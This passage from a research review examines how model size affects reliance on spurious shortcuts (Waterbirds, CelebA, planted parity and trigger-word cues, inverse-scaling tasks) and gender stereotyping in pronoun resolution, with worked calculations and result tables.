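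$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2\tilde\mu^2 d}{\mu_1^2\, n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function applied to each random feature. This implicit penalty lets the spurious feature in. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so once a model is much larger than its dataset, further growth should not change how much it relies on the shortcut. The proof applies to very wide random-feature models, which are much simpler than the networks Pham and colleagues trained.

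Pham and colleagues advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, but size alone left worst-group error high. In their comparison, ordinary training gave worst-group errors of 61% on Waterbirds, 42% on the hair-colour task and 33% on MNLI. Group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the worst group's loss, had published errors of 15%, 12% and 22%.

### Balancing labels without knowing the groups

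LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of size also depends on how the developer balances the labels, such as blond and not blond. This balancing requires no information about gender or background. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models of 3.4 to 101 million parameters for long enough to expose any harm from overfitting.

With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among models that did not. With no balancing, or an unsuitable method, larger models generally did no better or did worse. The largest declines came on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are correlated with toxicity.

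Which method is suitable depends on which label the exceptions have. One method deletes examples of the more common label until both labels are equally common. On CelebA, this removes people who are not blond and keeps every blond man, so the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it removes about 70% of the landbirds, including most of the 184 on water, and raises worst-group error.

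The alternative is to keep all the data and give the rarer label more weight, or show its examples more often. On CelebA and CivilComments this helped at first, but the benefit collapsed during long training. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few exceptions within the rarer label, and stopping training early at the right point seemed to reduce it. Sagawa and colleagues' analysis also predicts the collapse, because the weights given to examples lose their influence as a model comes to fit all the training data.

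LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced labels. On Waterbirds, larger models now improved much more. On CelebA, balancing lowered worst-group error at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones.

### Models with up to billions of parameters

In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested much larger pretrained models on Waterbirds. They used DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels, and trained only a simple classifier on each model's output. The table also gives results for classifiers trained on group-balanced samples from the separate validation images.

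| DINOv2 parameters | Worst-group error, ordinary training | Worst-group error, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 27.3% | 9.6% |
| 86 million | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| 300 million | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.1 billion | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Increasing model size helped a lot even without group labels, but balancing helped the smallest model about as much as switching to the largest. A developer limited to 21 million parameters could therefore make up most of the difference with a modest number of labelled images.

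The trend is probably due to better features. In another test, every cat in the training images was indoors and every dog was outdoors, while the test images reversed this. The training data had no exceptions to memorize, but worst-group error fell from 44.0% at 21 million parameters to 20.8% at 300 million, then rose slightly to 23.2% at 1.1 billion.

Larger models did not, however, put more of their attention (the weight a model gives to different parts of an image) on the bird. In the newer DINOv3 family, the 21-million-parameter model put 77% of its attention inside a box around the bird, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model put 58% there. Rammohan and colleagues therefore used a small DINOv2 model to choose which part of the image to keep and the 1.1-billion-parameter model to describe that part. Worst-group error was 5.6%, compared with 10.1% when the large model did both. The large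 models apparently take in more background but also describe the bird well enough for a classifier to tell it from the background.

Despite good pretraining, a face classifier using the 21-million-parameter DINOv2 model was still wrong on 69% of blond men in CelebA, though its average error was under 6%. Rammohan and colleagues did not report results for larger models on this task.

The results are more mixed for models that classify images without any training on the task. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to written descriptions, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The tests included the CelebA hair-colour task and UrbanCars, in which models classify a car as an urban or a country type when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow,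 may suggest the wrong answer.

Across all the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. Because larger models often differ in their training data too, Sarridis and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model's accuracy was 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst CelebA group and 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group.

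The last figure is weak evidence that size does harm. It averages 26 overlapping pairs from only 11 sets of models, and the differences ranged from a 48-point loss to a 35-point gain. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and the smaller in 13. The most consistent decline was in Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, where the "large" version did worse than the "base" version on UrbanCars in all five comparisons, by 10 to 48 points.

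These models could not have memorized the exceptions in CelebA or UrbanCars, so the study cannot test the mechanism that Sagawa and colleagues proposed. It does suggest how much of the failure on blond men comes from training on data in which they are rare. The SigLIP models, which were not trained on CelebA, had an average worst-group error of 13% on it, slightly below the subsampled network's 15.1%.

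The amount of pretraining data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did, with correlations of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. General accuracy was a poor predictor on UrbanCars, where two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group errors of 14% and 69%.

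## Shortcuts planted in training data and in prompts

Bird and face photographs contain many correlations that nobody has measured, so some researchers plant an artificial shortcut and know exactly how often it gives the right answer. In these experiments, a larger model sometimes avoids a shortcut that a smaller one relies on, and sometimes relies on it more than the smaller one does.

### The parity of a sum

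Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 is odd or even. The shortcut is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. This works for 4, 17, 9, 2, 11, because the largest number, 17, and the sum, 43, are both odd. Changing the 11 to 12 makes the sum 44, but the largest number is still 17, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

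The shortcut was right in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training sequences, and at 50% it carried no information. The test consisted of 2,048 sequences in which the shortcut was always wrong, so a model that relied on it would score close to zero. A run counted as a success if the model got all 2,048 right at any check during 15,000 passes through the training data.

The models had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input. The reported layer sizes imply about 35,000 parameters for the one-layer models and just under 70,000 for the two-layer models. The table gives the share of the 30 runs that succeeded.

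| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Strengthening the correlation helped the largest model but hurt the smallest, which learned the shortcut at 90% and kept using it. The smallest model had enough capacity for the true rule, since it learned that rule in a third of runs when the shortcut was useless.

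The two-layer models did not simply keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, contrary to what their spare capacity would suggest. That strategy would have failed on new sequences. Unlike in the photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, the true rule here is never wrong, so a model that learns it has nothing left to memorize.

Some models learned the rule but later lost it. With stronger weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training, 21 of 30 runs of the largest model still succeeded at 90%, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance.

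### Why a strong shortcut might help

The explanation that Chou and Hoang propose starts from how much each example contributes to training. If a model gives the right answer probability $p$, and $s$ is the score from which it computes that probability, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}\right| = 1-p.$$

An example that the model already gets right with probability 0.99 therefore pushes on the score with a strength of 0.01, while one that it gets right with probability 0.01 pushes with a strength of 0.99. Out of 100 examples, 90 easy ones would contribute 0.9 in total and 10 exceptions 9.9. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the exceptions account for most of the push, and a model with a second layer can use it to learn the true rule. A one-layer model has to use the same parameters for both rules, and it ends up following the shortcut.

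The measurements fit this account only in part. At the end of training with a 90% shortcut, the average gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times that from ordinary examples in the smallest model and 16.8 times in the largest. But any model that knows only the shortcut should have a ratio of about 9, because it does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The gradient is then proportional to 0.1 for each ordinary example and 0.9 for each exception, and since there are nine times as many ordinary examples, the two groups' gradients cancel. The smallest model was stuck at this balance. The largest model's higher ratio was measured at the end of training, when most runs had already found the rule, so it can't show that the exceptions' extra weight caused the discovery.

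Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational and leave direct interventions to future work. One of their results also complicates their account. When the shortcut was uninformative, the gradients from the two kinds of example stopped opposing each other in 28 of 30 runs of the largest model, but the model did not learn the rule in any of those 28 runs.

Another possible explanation is that the shortcut teaches part of the real task. A model must learn which numbers are odd both to use the shortcut and to work out whether the sum is odd. In the largest model, the attention heads' output correlated with oddness at 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest, close to the maximum possible 0.87, but at only 0.29 when the shortcut was uninformative. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from the one based on gradients.

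Model size had a less consistent effect than the correlation did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the first number as the shortcut, the largest model's success rate again rose from 0% to 77%. They also replaced odd and even with remainders after division by 3. When the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, the order of the models reversed. The smallest model succeeded in 50% of runs when the shortcut was right half the time, while no two-layer model exceeded 27% at any setting. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this. On an easier version of the original task, with numbers from 0 to 10, the largest model succeeded in all ten runs at every setting, even with no correlation.

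A mathematical analysis suggests that exceptions to the shortcut also have to be common enough. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a network with one hidden layer on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs match, and a third input serves as the shortcut. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions are extremely rare, success on the ordinary examples then slows further learning, and the network remains wrong on nearly every exception, even after training on enough data to learn the true rule without the shortcut present.

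In their simulations with more exceptions, the true rule eventually overtook the shortcut, with some neurons specializing in one and some in the other. For a single idealized neuron, they derived the rate at which the true rule grows once the shortcut is in place:

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. This gives 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the true rule would take more than four times as long to catch up. These results support the idea that a network can learn a shortcut and then move beyond it. They do not support the finding that an uninformative shortcut is the worst case, because a network of this kind can learn the rule when there is no shortcut at all.

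### How easily a model can extract a feature

Both of these tasks have a shortcut that is much simpler than the correct rule. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Both make a model more likely to use the feature. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the background may be less predictive than the bird but more available because it covers more of the picture.

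To vary the two properties independently, the researchers generated inputs of 100 numbers as

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_c$ are the values of the shortcut and core features, $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and the $\alpha$s set how strongly each feature appears. In one experiment, the core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong.

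When two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier makes some use of the weaker one. The researchers therefore measured

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

where reliance is higher the more closely a classifier's answers follow the shortcut rather than the core feature. Networks often preferred the stronger signal even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with depth. Linear models had little of it, while adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. The same preference appeared in the image network ResNet-18 when the shortcut was the colour of a large circle and the core feature the colour of a small square.

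Depth therefore increased shortcut reliance here but reduced it in most of the parity experiments. Extra layers add no ability that the task here requires, because even a linear model can use the core feature that Hermann and colleagues constructed. Preferring the shortcut also lowers accuracy by only about five points. In the parity task, by contrast, a model that relies on the 90% shortcut gets a tenth of its training examples wrong, and a second layer makes it easier to learn a rule that gets them all right. The result also concerns depth rather than parameter count, since a wide, shallow network can have as many parameters as a deep one.

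### Text classifiers that learn a publisher's style

A model is even less likely to abandon a shortcut if the training data contain no exceptions to it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular collection of real and fake news with this problem. All 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from other outlets, so a model can separate them by house style without learning anything about truth. Removing the agency's name and duplicate articles did little to eliminate this shortcut. A simple classifier still scored 0.93 out of 1 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words.

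Verma compared a linear model, which gives a weight to each of 50,000 words and word pairs, with DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer with about 66 million parameters. To weaken the shortcut, he trained both on some subject categories and tested them on others. He measured average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every fake article above every real one and about 0.12 when it ranks this test set at random.

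| Model | Ordinary test | New subjects | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 50,000 weights | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 5.2 |
| DistilBERT, 66 million | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 12.9 |

DistilBERT, the larger model, did better than the linear model on the ordinary test, but its score fell 2.5 times as much when the subjects changed. All five DistilBERT runs did worse on new subjects than the linear model, so one unlucky run does not explain the result. At its default threshold, DistilBERT labelled almost everything fake. It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the problem.

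However, the size of the gap depends on which linear classifier is compared with DistilBERT. Another one, logistic regression, lost 9.7 points. DistilBERT also received text with punctuation and digits, which Verma removed for the linear models. Punctuation is part of a publisher's style, so it may have given DistilBERT more shortcuts to learn, although Verma argues that the difference favoured DistilBERT and so cannot explain its larger loss. The new subjects also came partly from different sections and sources, so more than the topic changed.

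The models had not learned to recognize false claims. When Verma tested them on short political statements from LIAR, a separate fact-checking collection, the linear models had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56 and DistilBERT had 0.57, where chance is 0.5. DistilBERT's greater capacity improved its fit to the shortcut, but nothing in the training data required it to learn anything else.

In earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, larger models had mostly done better. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, fine-tuned BERT (110 million parameters) and three Llama models (7 to 13 billion) on reviews and short comments. In one test, they inserted the word "honestly" into every five-star review, no one-star reviews and some of those in between, then reversed the pattern in the test set. Across 12 such shortcuts, the Llama models' performance fell less than BERT's in 33 of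 36 comparisons.

Among the Llama models, the effect of a shortcut did not consistently rise or fall with size. When the shortcut was the word "honestly" in restaurant and shop reviews, the score fell by 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 56 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 31 for BERT. With the same word in comments labelled by emotion, the smaller Llama 2 model's score fell by 32 points and the larger one's by 11.

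### Cues planted in prompts

A language model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without further training. In 2023, two groups reported that larger models were more prone to this.

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new review to classify. They added an irrelevant word or sentence, the trigger, to the examples with one label, then added it to test reviews with the other label. A model that had connected the trigger with the first label would get those reviews wrong.

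The smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, lost only 0.2 points on one set of film reviews when the trigger was a word. The 774-million-parameter version lost 51. But the smaller model was right only 50% of the time to begin with, which is no better than chance, so a misleading word could not lower its score much.

Meta's OPT models make a better comparison because even the smallest could do the task. The table shows the average reported drop in accuracy across four classification datasets, and across two datasets in which models had to extract a name or date from a sentence.

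| OPT parameters | Classification, trigger word | Classification, trigger sentence | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

The largest model was clearly the most susceptible to a single-word shortcut. When the shortcut was a whole sentence, size made little difference. On extraction tasks, the two larger models lost less performance than the two smaller ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts in both kinds of task, but their extraction results do not support this.

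*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that collected tasks on which larger language models did worse. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must decide whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but the final question breaks this pattern. For instance, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake, but a model that judges by the outcome will say he was right.

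Small models answered roughly at random. Accuracy fell below chance at around $10^{22}$ training operations, which by a common rule of thumb is enough to train a 6-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. GPT-4, the newest model in the comparison, did well, although the earlier decline had seemed to warn that further growth would make the problem worse. In PaLM, a Google family of up to 540 billion parameters, accuracy fell with size and then recovered strongly. Other families showed only the decline, so the recovery did not come at one particular size. The contest results, which cover models up to early 2023, are therefore poor evidence that today's larger models are more easily misled.

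### Detecting a shortcut and doing without it

A model needs one ability to detect a shortcut, by noticing a cue and connecting it with an answer, and another to reach the right answer when the cue is missing or misleading. McKenzie and colleagues similarly propose that, on several of the contest's tasks, the smallest models can do neither an easy distracting task nor the real one, larger models can do only the easy one, and still larger models may be able to do both.

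Suppose a small model is right 50% of the time whether the cue helps or misleads. A medium-sized model is right 95% of the time when the cue helps and 20% when it misleads, and a large model scores 95% and 90%. The gaps between the two conditions are 0, 75 and 5 points, respectively. Comparing only the small and medium models would suggest that size increases shortcut reliance, while comparing only the medium and large models would suggest the opposite. Reporting only the gap would also make the small model look the most robust, although it can't do the task.

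Many of the conflicting results fit this pattern. The smallest GPT-2 did not detect the trigger word well enough to use it. The 4-million-parameter model that Sanh and colleagues trained detected its word-overlap shortcut very well but could not perform well without it.

Whether a model relies on a shortcut depends on more than its capacity. For both the one-layer parity model and DistilBERT, the deciding factor was what the training data rewarded. The parity model could represent the true rule but rarely learned it once the shortcut became useful. DistilBERT had far more capacity than the linear model, but its training data had no examples that would teach it to judge truth separately from style.

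### Irrelevant words in a prompt

Small models can also seem less biased because they respond less to their prompts. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that an irrelevant word in the prompt tends to influence what a model writes, and they observed this in 13 leading models. They call it semantic leakage, which is unrelated to training-data leakage.

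Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested whether smaller models do this less, using four Qwen2.5 models. She compared the continuation of a prompt such as "Ivory is a student. Her favorite color is" with the continuation of the second sentence alone. If $c$ is the word that might leak, $t$ the continuation with that word in the prompt, $u$ the continuation without it, and $\mathrm{sim}$ a measure of similarity in meaning, the score for one prompt is

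$$
\text{leak rate} =
\begin{cases}
100 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c,t) > \mathrm{sim}(c,u),\\
50 & \text{if they are equal},\\
0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(c,t) < \mathrm{sim}(c,u).
\end{cases}
$$

An average of 50 means no leakage. Smilga used the original 109 prompts and a larger new set about colours. She measured similarity with BERT-score and SentenceBERT, each of which uses a small language model to compare the texts.

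| Parameters | Original prompts, BERT-score | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERT-score | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 billion | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model had the lowest score on three of the four measures, but the scores did not rise steadily with size. The 3-billion-parameter model often scored highest, mainly because it tended to repeat the colour from the prompt. Smilga had to use a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model, so it differed from the other models in more than size.

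The smallest model scored low on leakage partly because its output depended less on details in the prompt. After a sentence about a house painted black, green, brown or orange, it continued "She saw a" with the same tree in the yard each time. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote something different for each colour, including a "ghostly figure" for the black house. If the colour doesn't affect a model's output, it can't leak, but details that matter may not affect the output either.

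The smallest model had no such advantage when the prompt contained a name like Ivory or an expression like "rose-colored glasses". It scored about 71 on both similarity measures, compared with 61 and 65 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The prompts with names most resemble social stereotyping, because the model infers something about a person from an irrelevant association. The reversal is weak evidence, because Smilga built only 60 prompts with names or expressions, all from four templates.

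## Gender stereotypes in pronoun resolution

In a sentence about a person with a stereotyped job, a pronoun can have only one correct reading, so the errors a model makes by following the stereotype can be counted. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, used such sentences to test whether larger language models are more biased about gender and occupation. Larger models appeared more biased in one of their two tests and less biased in the other.

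The study tested three families of models pretrained to fill in missing words: RoBERTa (about 125 and 355 million parameters), DeBERTa (about 140, 400 and 750 million) and T5 (about 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion).

### A blank without a right answer

The first test used sentences such as "___ worked as a plumber" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Models tend to favour one pronoun whatever the job, so the researchers divided each probability by its value when the occupation was hidden too. For an occupation that is mostly male in US employment statistics, the bias score is

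$$\log\frac{p(\text{he}\mid\text{occupation})}{p(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p(\text{she}\mid\text{occupation})}{p(\text{she})},$$

and for a mostly female occupation the two terms change places. Suppose the word "plumber" raises the probability of "he" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of "she" from 0.2 to 0.1. The score is then $\log 1.5 - \log 0.5 \approx 1.1$.

The average score rose with size in both RoBERTa and T5. The share of occupations with a positive score also rose in T5 but was the same in the two RoBERTa models. Two other wordings gave similar results, with one exception for the largest T5. A software problem prevented testing DeBERTa.

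Nothing in these sentences indicates the plumber's gender. Most plumbers are men, so a model that predicts text well should give "he" a higher probability, and larger models predict text better. The score therefore measures how well a model has learned the association, not whether it would follow the association against the evidence in a sentence.

### The engineer and the client

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger et al., 2018) introduced Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations. In one, an engineer informs a client that "she would need more time" for a project. "She" must be the engineer, who is doing the work, but most engineers are men, so the stereotype suggests the client. Rudinger and colleagues call this a "gotcha" sentence. With "he" in place of "she", the stereotype suggests the right person. In sentences where the pronoun refers to the client, the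 version with "he" is the gotcha, so every pair of "he" and "she" sentences contains exactly one.

People find the test sentences easy. Ten annotators judged each one, and the majority chose the intended answer for 718 of the 720. The three programs that Rudinger and colleagues tested were much less accurate, and all three did worse on "gotcha" sentences, where the gender stereotype for an occupation points to the wrong answer. None of them matched "she" to a manager, although 38.5% of US managers were women.

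Tal and colleagues used a version of Winogender in which the model must decide whether a second sentence, such as "The engineer would need more time", follows from the first. They fine-tuned all the models on MNLI and then on a smaller dataset of the same kind. They counted a gender error when a model gave different answers to two examples that differed only in the pronoun. A model could avoid such errors by always giving the same answer, but in each family the larger models were more accurate and more consistent. They thus made fewer gender errors on this test, although they had looked more biased on the first.

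### The share and the number of stereotyped errors

To reconcile the two results, Tal and colleagues looked at the kinds of error that remained. A gender error is stereotypical if the model gets the gotcha sentence wrong and its partner right, and anti-stereotypical if it does the reverse. The table gives each kind as a share of all the model's errors on Winogender.

| Model | Parameters (approximate) | All gender errors | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
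|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 140 million | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa large | 400 million | 32% | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 750 million | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 22% | 21% | 1% |
| T5 base | 220 million | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| T5 large | 770 million | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| T5 3B | 3 billion | 17% | 16% | 1% |

The share of errors that were stereotypical rose with model size in every family, and Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way. But a larger model can still make fewer stereotypical errors if it makes few enough errors overall. Suppose, with invented totals, that DeBERTa base makes 20 errors and DeBERTa xlarge makes 5. With stereotypical shares of 17% and 41%, the base model would make 3.4 stereotypical errors and the xlarge model about 2.

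The error rate matters most to the people the model writes about. A female engineer wants to know how often a summary of her emails will confuse her with her client, and in this example the larger model is better for her. A company choosing between the two models for this work should also compare their error rates.

The share is more useful to a developer trying to improve a model. If 41% of the errors are stereotypical, removing the influence of gender could eliminate that proportion, compared with about one in six for the smaller model. The share also indicates the direction of the remaining errors. A small model that errs in both directions sometimes also mistakes a male engineer for his client, whereas all of DeBERTa xlarge's gender errors followed the stereotype.

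The paper reports stereotypical errors as a share of gender errors, not as a count, so whether they became fewer in larger models depends on how far total gender errors fell. In DeBERTa, stereotypical errors made up 85% of gender errors in the smallest model and all of them in the largest, so their number fell only if total gender errors dropped by more than about 15%. The corresponding thresholds are about 32% for RoBERTa and 40% for T5.

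### More bias or fewer other mistakes

Tal and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up more social bias because they can memorize more. Larger models do memorize more training text, as the GPT-Neo experiments showed, but Tal and colleagues did not measure memorization in their own models. Memorization is also a poor explanation for stereotypes. The link between "nurse" and "she" appears in many texts, so a model that learns it has generalized from those texts and need not have stored any particular one.

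A model's errors can also become more stereotyped just because it gets better at the task. Consider a simple calculation in which a model adds up the clue in the sentence, with strength $m$, the pull of the stereotype, with strength $b$, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The stereotype works against the clue in gotcha sentences and with it in the others, so the error rates are

$$\Phi(-(m-b)) \text{ for gotchas} \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(-(m+b)) \text{ for the others},$$

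where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Let the stereotype have strength 0.3 in two models. A weak model with $m = 0.5$ gets 42% of gotchas and 21% of other sentences wrong. A strong model with $m = 2$ gets 4.5% and 1.1% wrong. Gotchas account for two thirds of the weak model's errors and four fifths of the strong model's, even though the stereotype is equally strong in both. The rising shares in the table are therefore weak evidence of stronger bias. The fill-in-the-blank scores are better evidence that the association itself grew, at least in RoBERTa and T5.

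The shares are also imprecise because the inference version of Winogender has only 356 items. A model that answers 94% of them correctly makes about 22 errors. If nine of those are stereotypical, the share is 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 61%. Each model family had only two or three sizes. The T5 results came from the best of five training runs, with no indication of how much the runs differed.

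### A wider range of sizes, and different training text

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) covers a much wider range of sizes, from DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher down to a version with 44 million parameters. On sentences such as "The nurse was a", followed by a male or female word, bias showed no consistent relation to size. Changing "was" to "is" altered the result, and bias was much lower when the researchers counted only the words "male" and "female" instead of a long list of gendered terms. On Winogender, larger models were more accurate on both gotchas and other sentences, though gotchas remained much harder. Since the test was the same for every model, higher accuracy on gotchas means fewer errors in the direction of the stereotype.

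The training text may explain some of the inconsistency on fill-in-the-blank tests. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT models with 11, 29, 42 and 110 million parameters on Wikipedia, on Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages), or on a mixture of the two. Models trained on the same kind of text were given the same material in the same order for 8,000 steps. The researchers then measured how far each model's preference for "he" or "she" shifted across 28 occupations.

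In models trained on Wikipedia, the gap between male and female pronouns grew slightly with model size. With Common Crawl it seemed to shrink, and with the mixture there was no consistent trend. Some occupations were more closely tied to one gender in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl. "Professor" appeared significantly more often with male pronouns, and "model" with female ones. Larger models might learn these associations more fully. However, the score ignored the direction of the gap, so a strong preference for "she" for software engineers would count as just as biased as a strong preference for "he".

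Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and measured how often they wrongly flagged harmless sentences that mentioned groups such as Muslims or elderly people. Larger models made fewer of these mistakes and treated the groups more evenly, regardless of their training text. Models of every size still had unusually high error rates on sentences with words such as "gay" and "queer". As in the work of Tal and colleagues, size helped on a task with correct answers even where it strengthened stereotyped associations. These BERT models had little training, though, and the largest was smaller than any model Tal and colleagues tested.

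### Associations in newer models

Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, repeated the comparison of sizes with modern models in 30 European languages. They took sentences linked to 16 gender stereotypes, such as "I am emotional", and compared a model's probability for a version spoken by a man with one spoken by a woman. From these they computed

$$g_s = \frac{q_m}{q_f},$$

where $q_m$ is the model's average preference for the male version of sentences with a masculine stereotype, and $q_f$ is the same preference for sentences with a feminine one. Dividing the two allows for models that prefer male forms everywhere, and a score above 1 indicates stereotyping.

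The score rose with size in every model family with more than one size. In Qwen 2.5, 13 of the 16 stereotypes grew stronger between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions did not reliably reduce the effect and sometimes increased it. Rowe and colleagues attribute the trend to ability, because models generally had higher scores in languages they officially supported. Like the plumber sentence, these sentences give no evidence of the speaker's gender, so the results extend the first test of Tal and colleagues but not the second.

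*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found the opposite trend, with smaller models generally predicting gender more confidently. The bias score was 2.25 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 1.65 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, both towards men. The two models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

Such tests remain sensitive to small changes in wording. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) adapted Winogender sentences so that models had to choose the pronoun, and found that adding a preceding sentence could make the pronoun probabilities unstable in all the models tested. Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 16 models that score possible answers during chatbot training.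 Six showed no significant gender preference on Winogender, but three of these preferred stereotypical sentences on another test, StereoSet.

### Pronoun resolution in newer models

Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, found typing errors in Winogender, pairs that were not properly parallel, and only four templates out of 120 with pronouns such as "him". Their corrected and enlarged set was harder for every model. FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, scored near chance with about 80 million parameters, but with 3 billion it scored 97% on the original set and 89% on the new one.

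Gautam and colleagues also devised a measure of bias that excludes sentences a model cannot handle. They kept a pair of sentences only if the model resolved both correctly with at least one pronoun. If it failed on the same pair with another pronoun, they counted that as bias. By this measure, the version of SpanBERT with about 110 million parameters was more biased than the one with about 340 million.

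The two versions were also biased about different occupations. For a given form of "he" or "she", only 10 to 18% of the occupations that showed bias in either version did so in both. The smaller version tended to match "she" with machinists, while the larger one tended to match it with hairdressers and painters. Some of the smaller version's bias was therefore arbitrary rather than based on real stereotypes, much like the anti-stereotypical errors that Tal and colleagues found mostly in their smaller models.

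*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer check on the stereotyped share. It compares encoders and decoders at six sizes, all trained on the same data, except that the largest models were trained on only a third of it. Encoders, like BERT, use the text on both sides of a missing word, while decoders, like most chatbots, predict the next token from the text before it. The table shows accuracy on Winogender. The figures for other (non-gotcha) sentences are calculated from the published accuracies for "he", "she" and gotcha sentences, which is possible because half of the "he" and "she" sentences are gotchas.

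| Parameters | Encoder, gotchas | Encoder, others | Decoder, gotchas | Decoder, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 50.0% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 52.0% |
| 32 million | 52.9% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 68 million | 56.7% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| 150 million | 57.5% | 57.5% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
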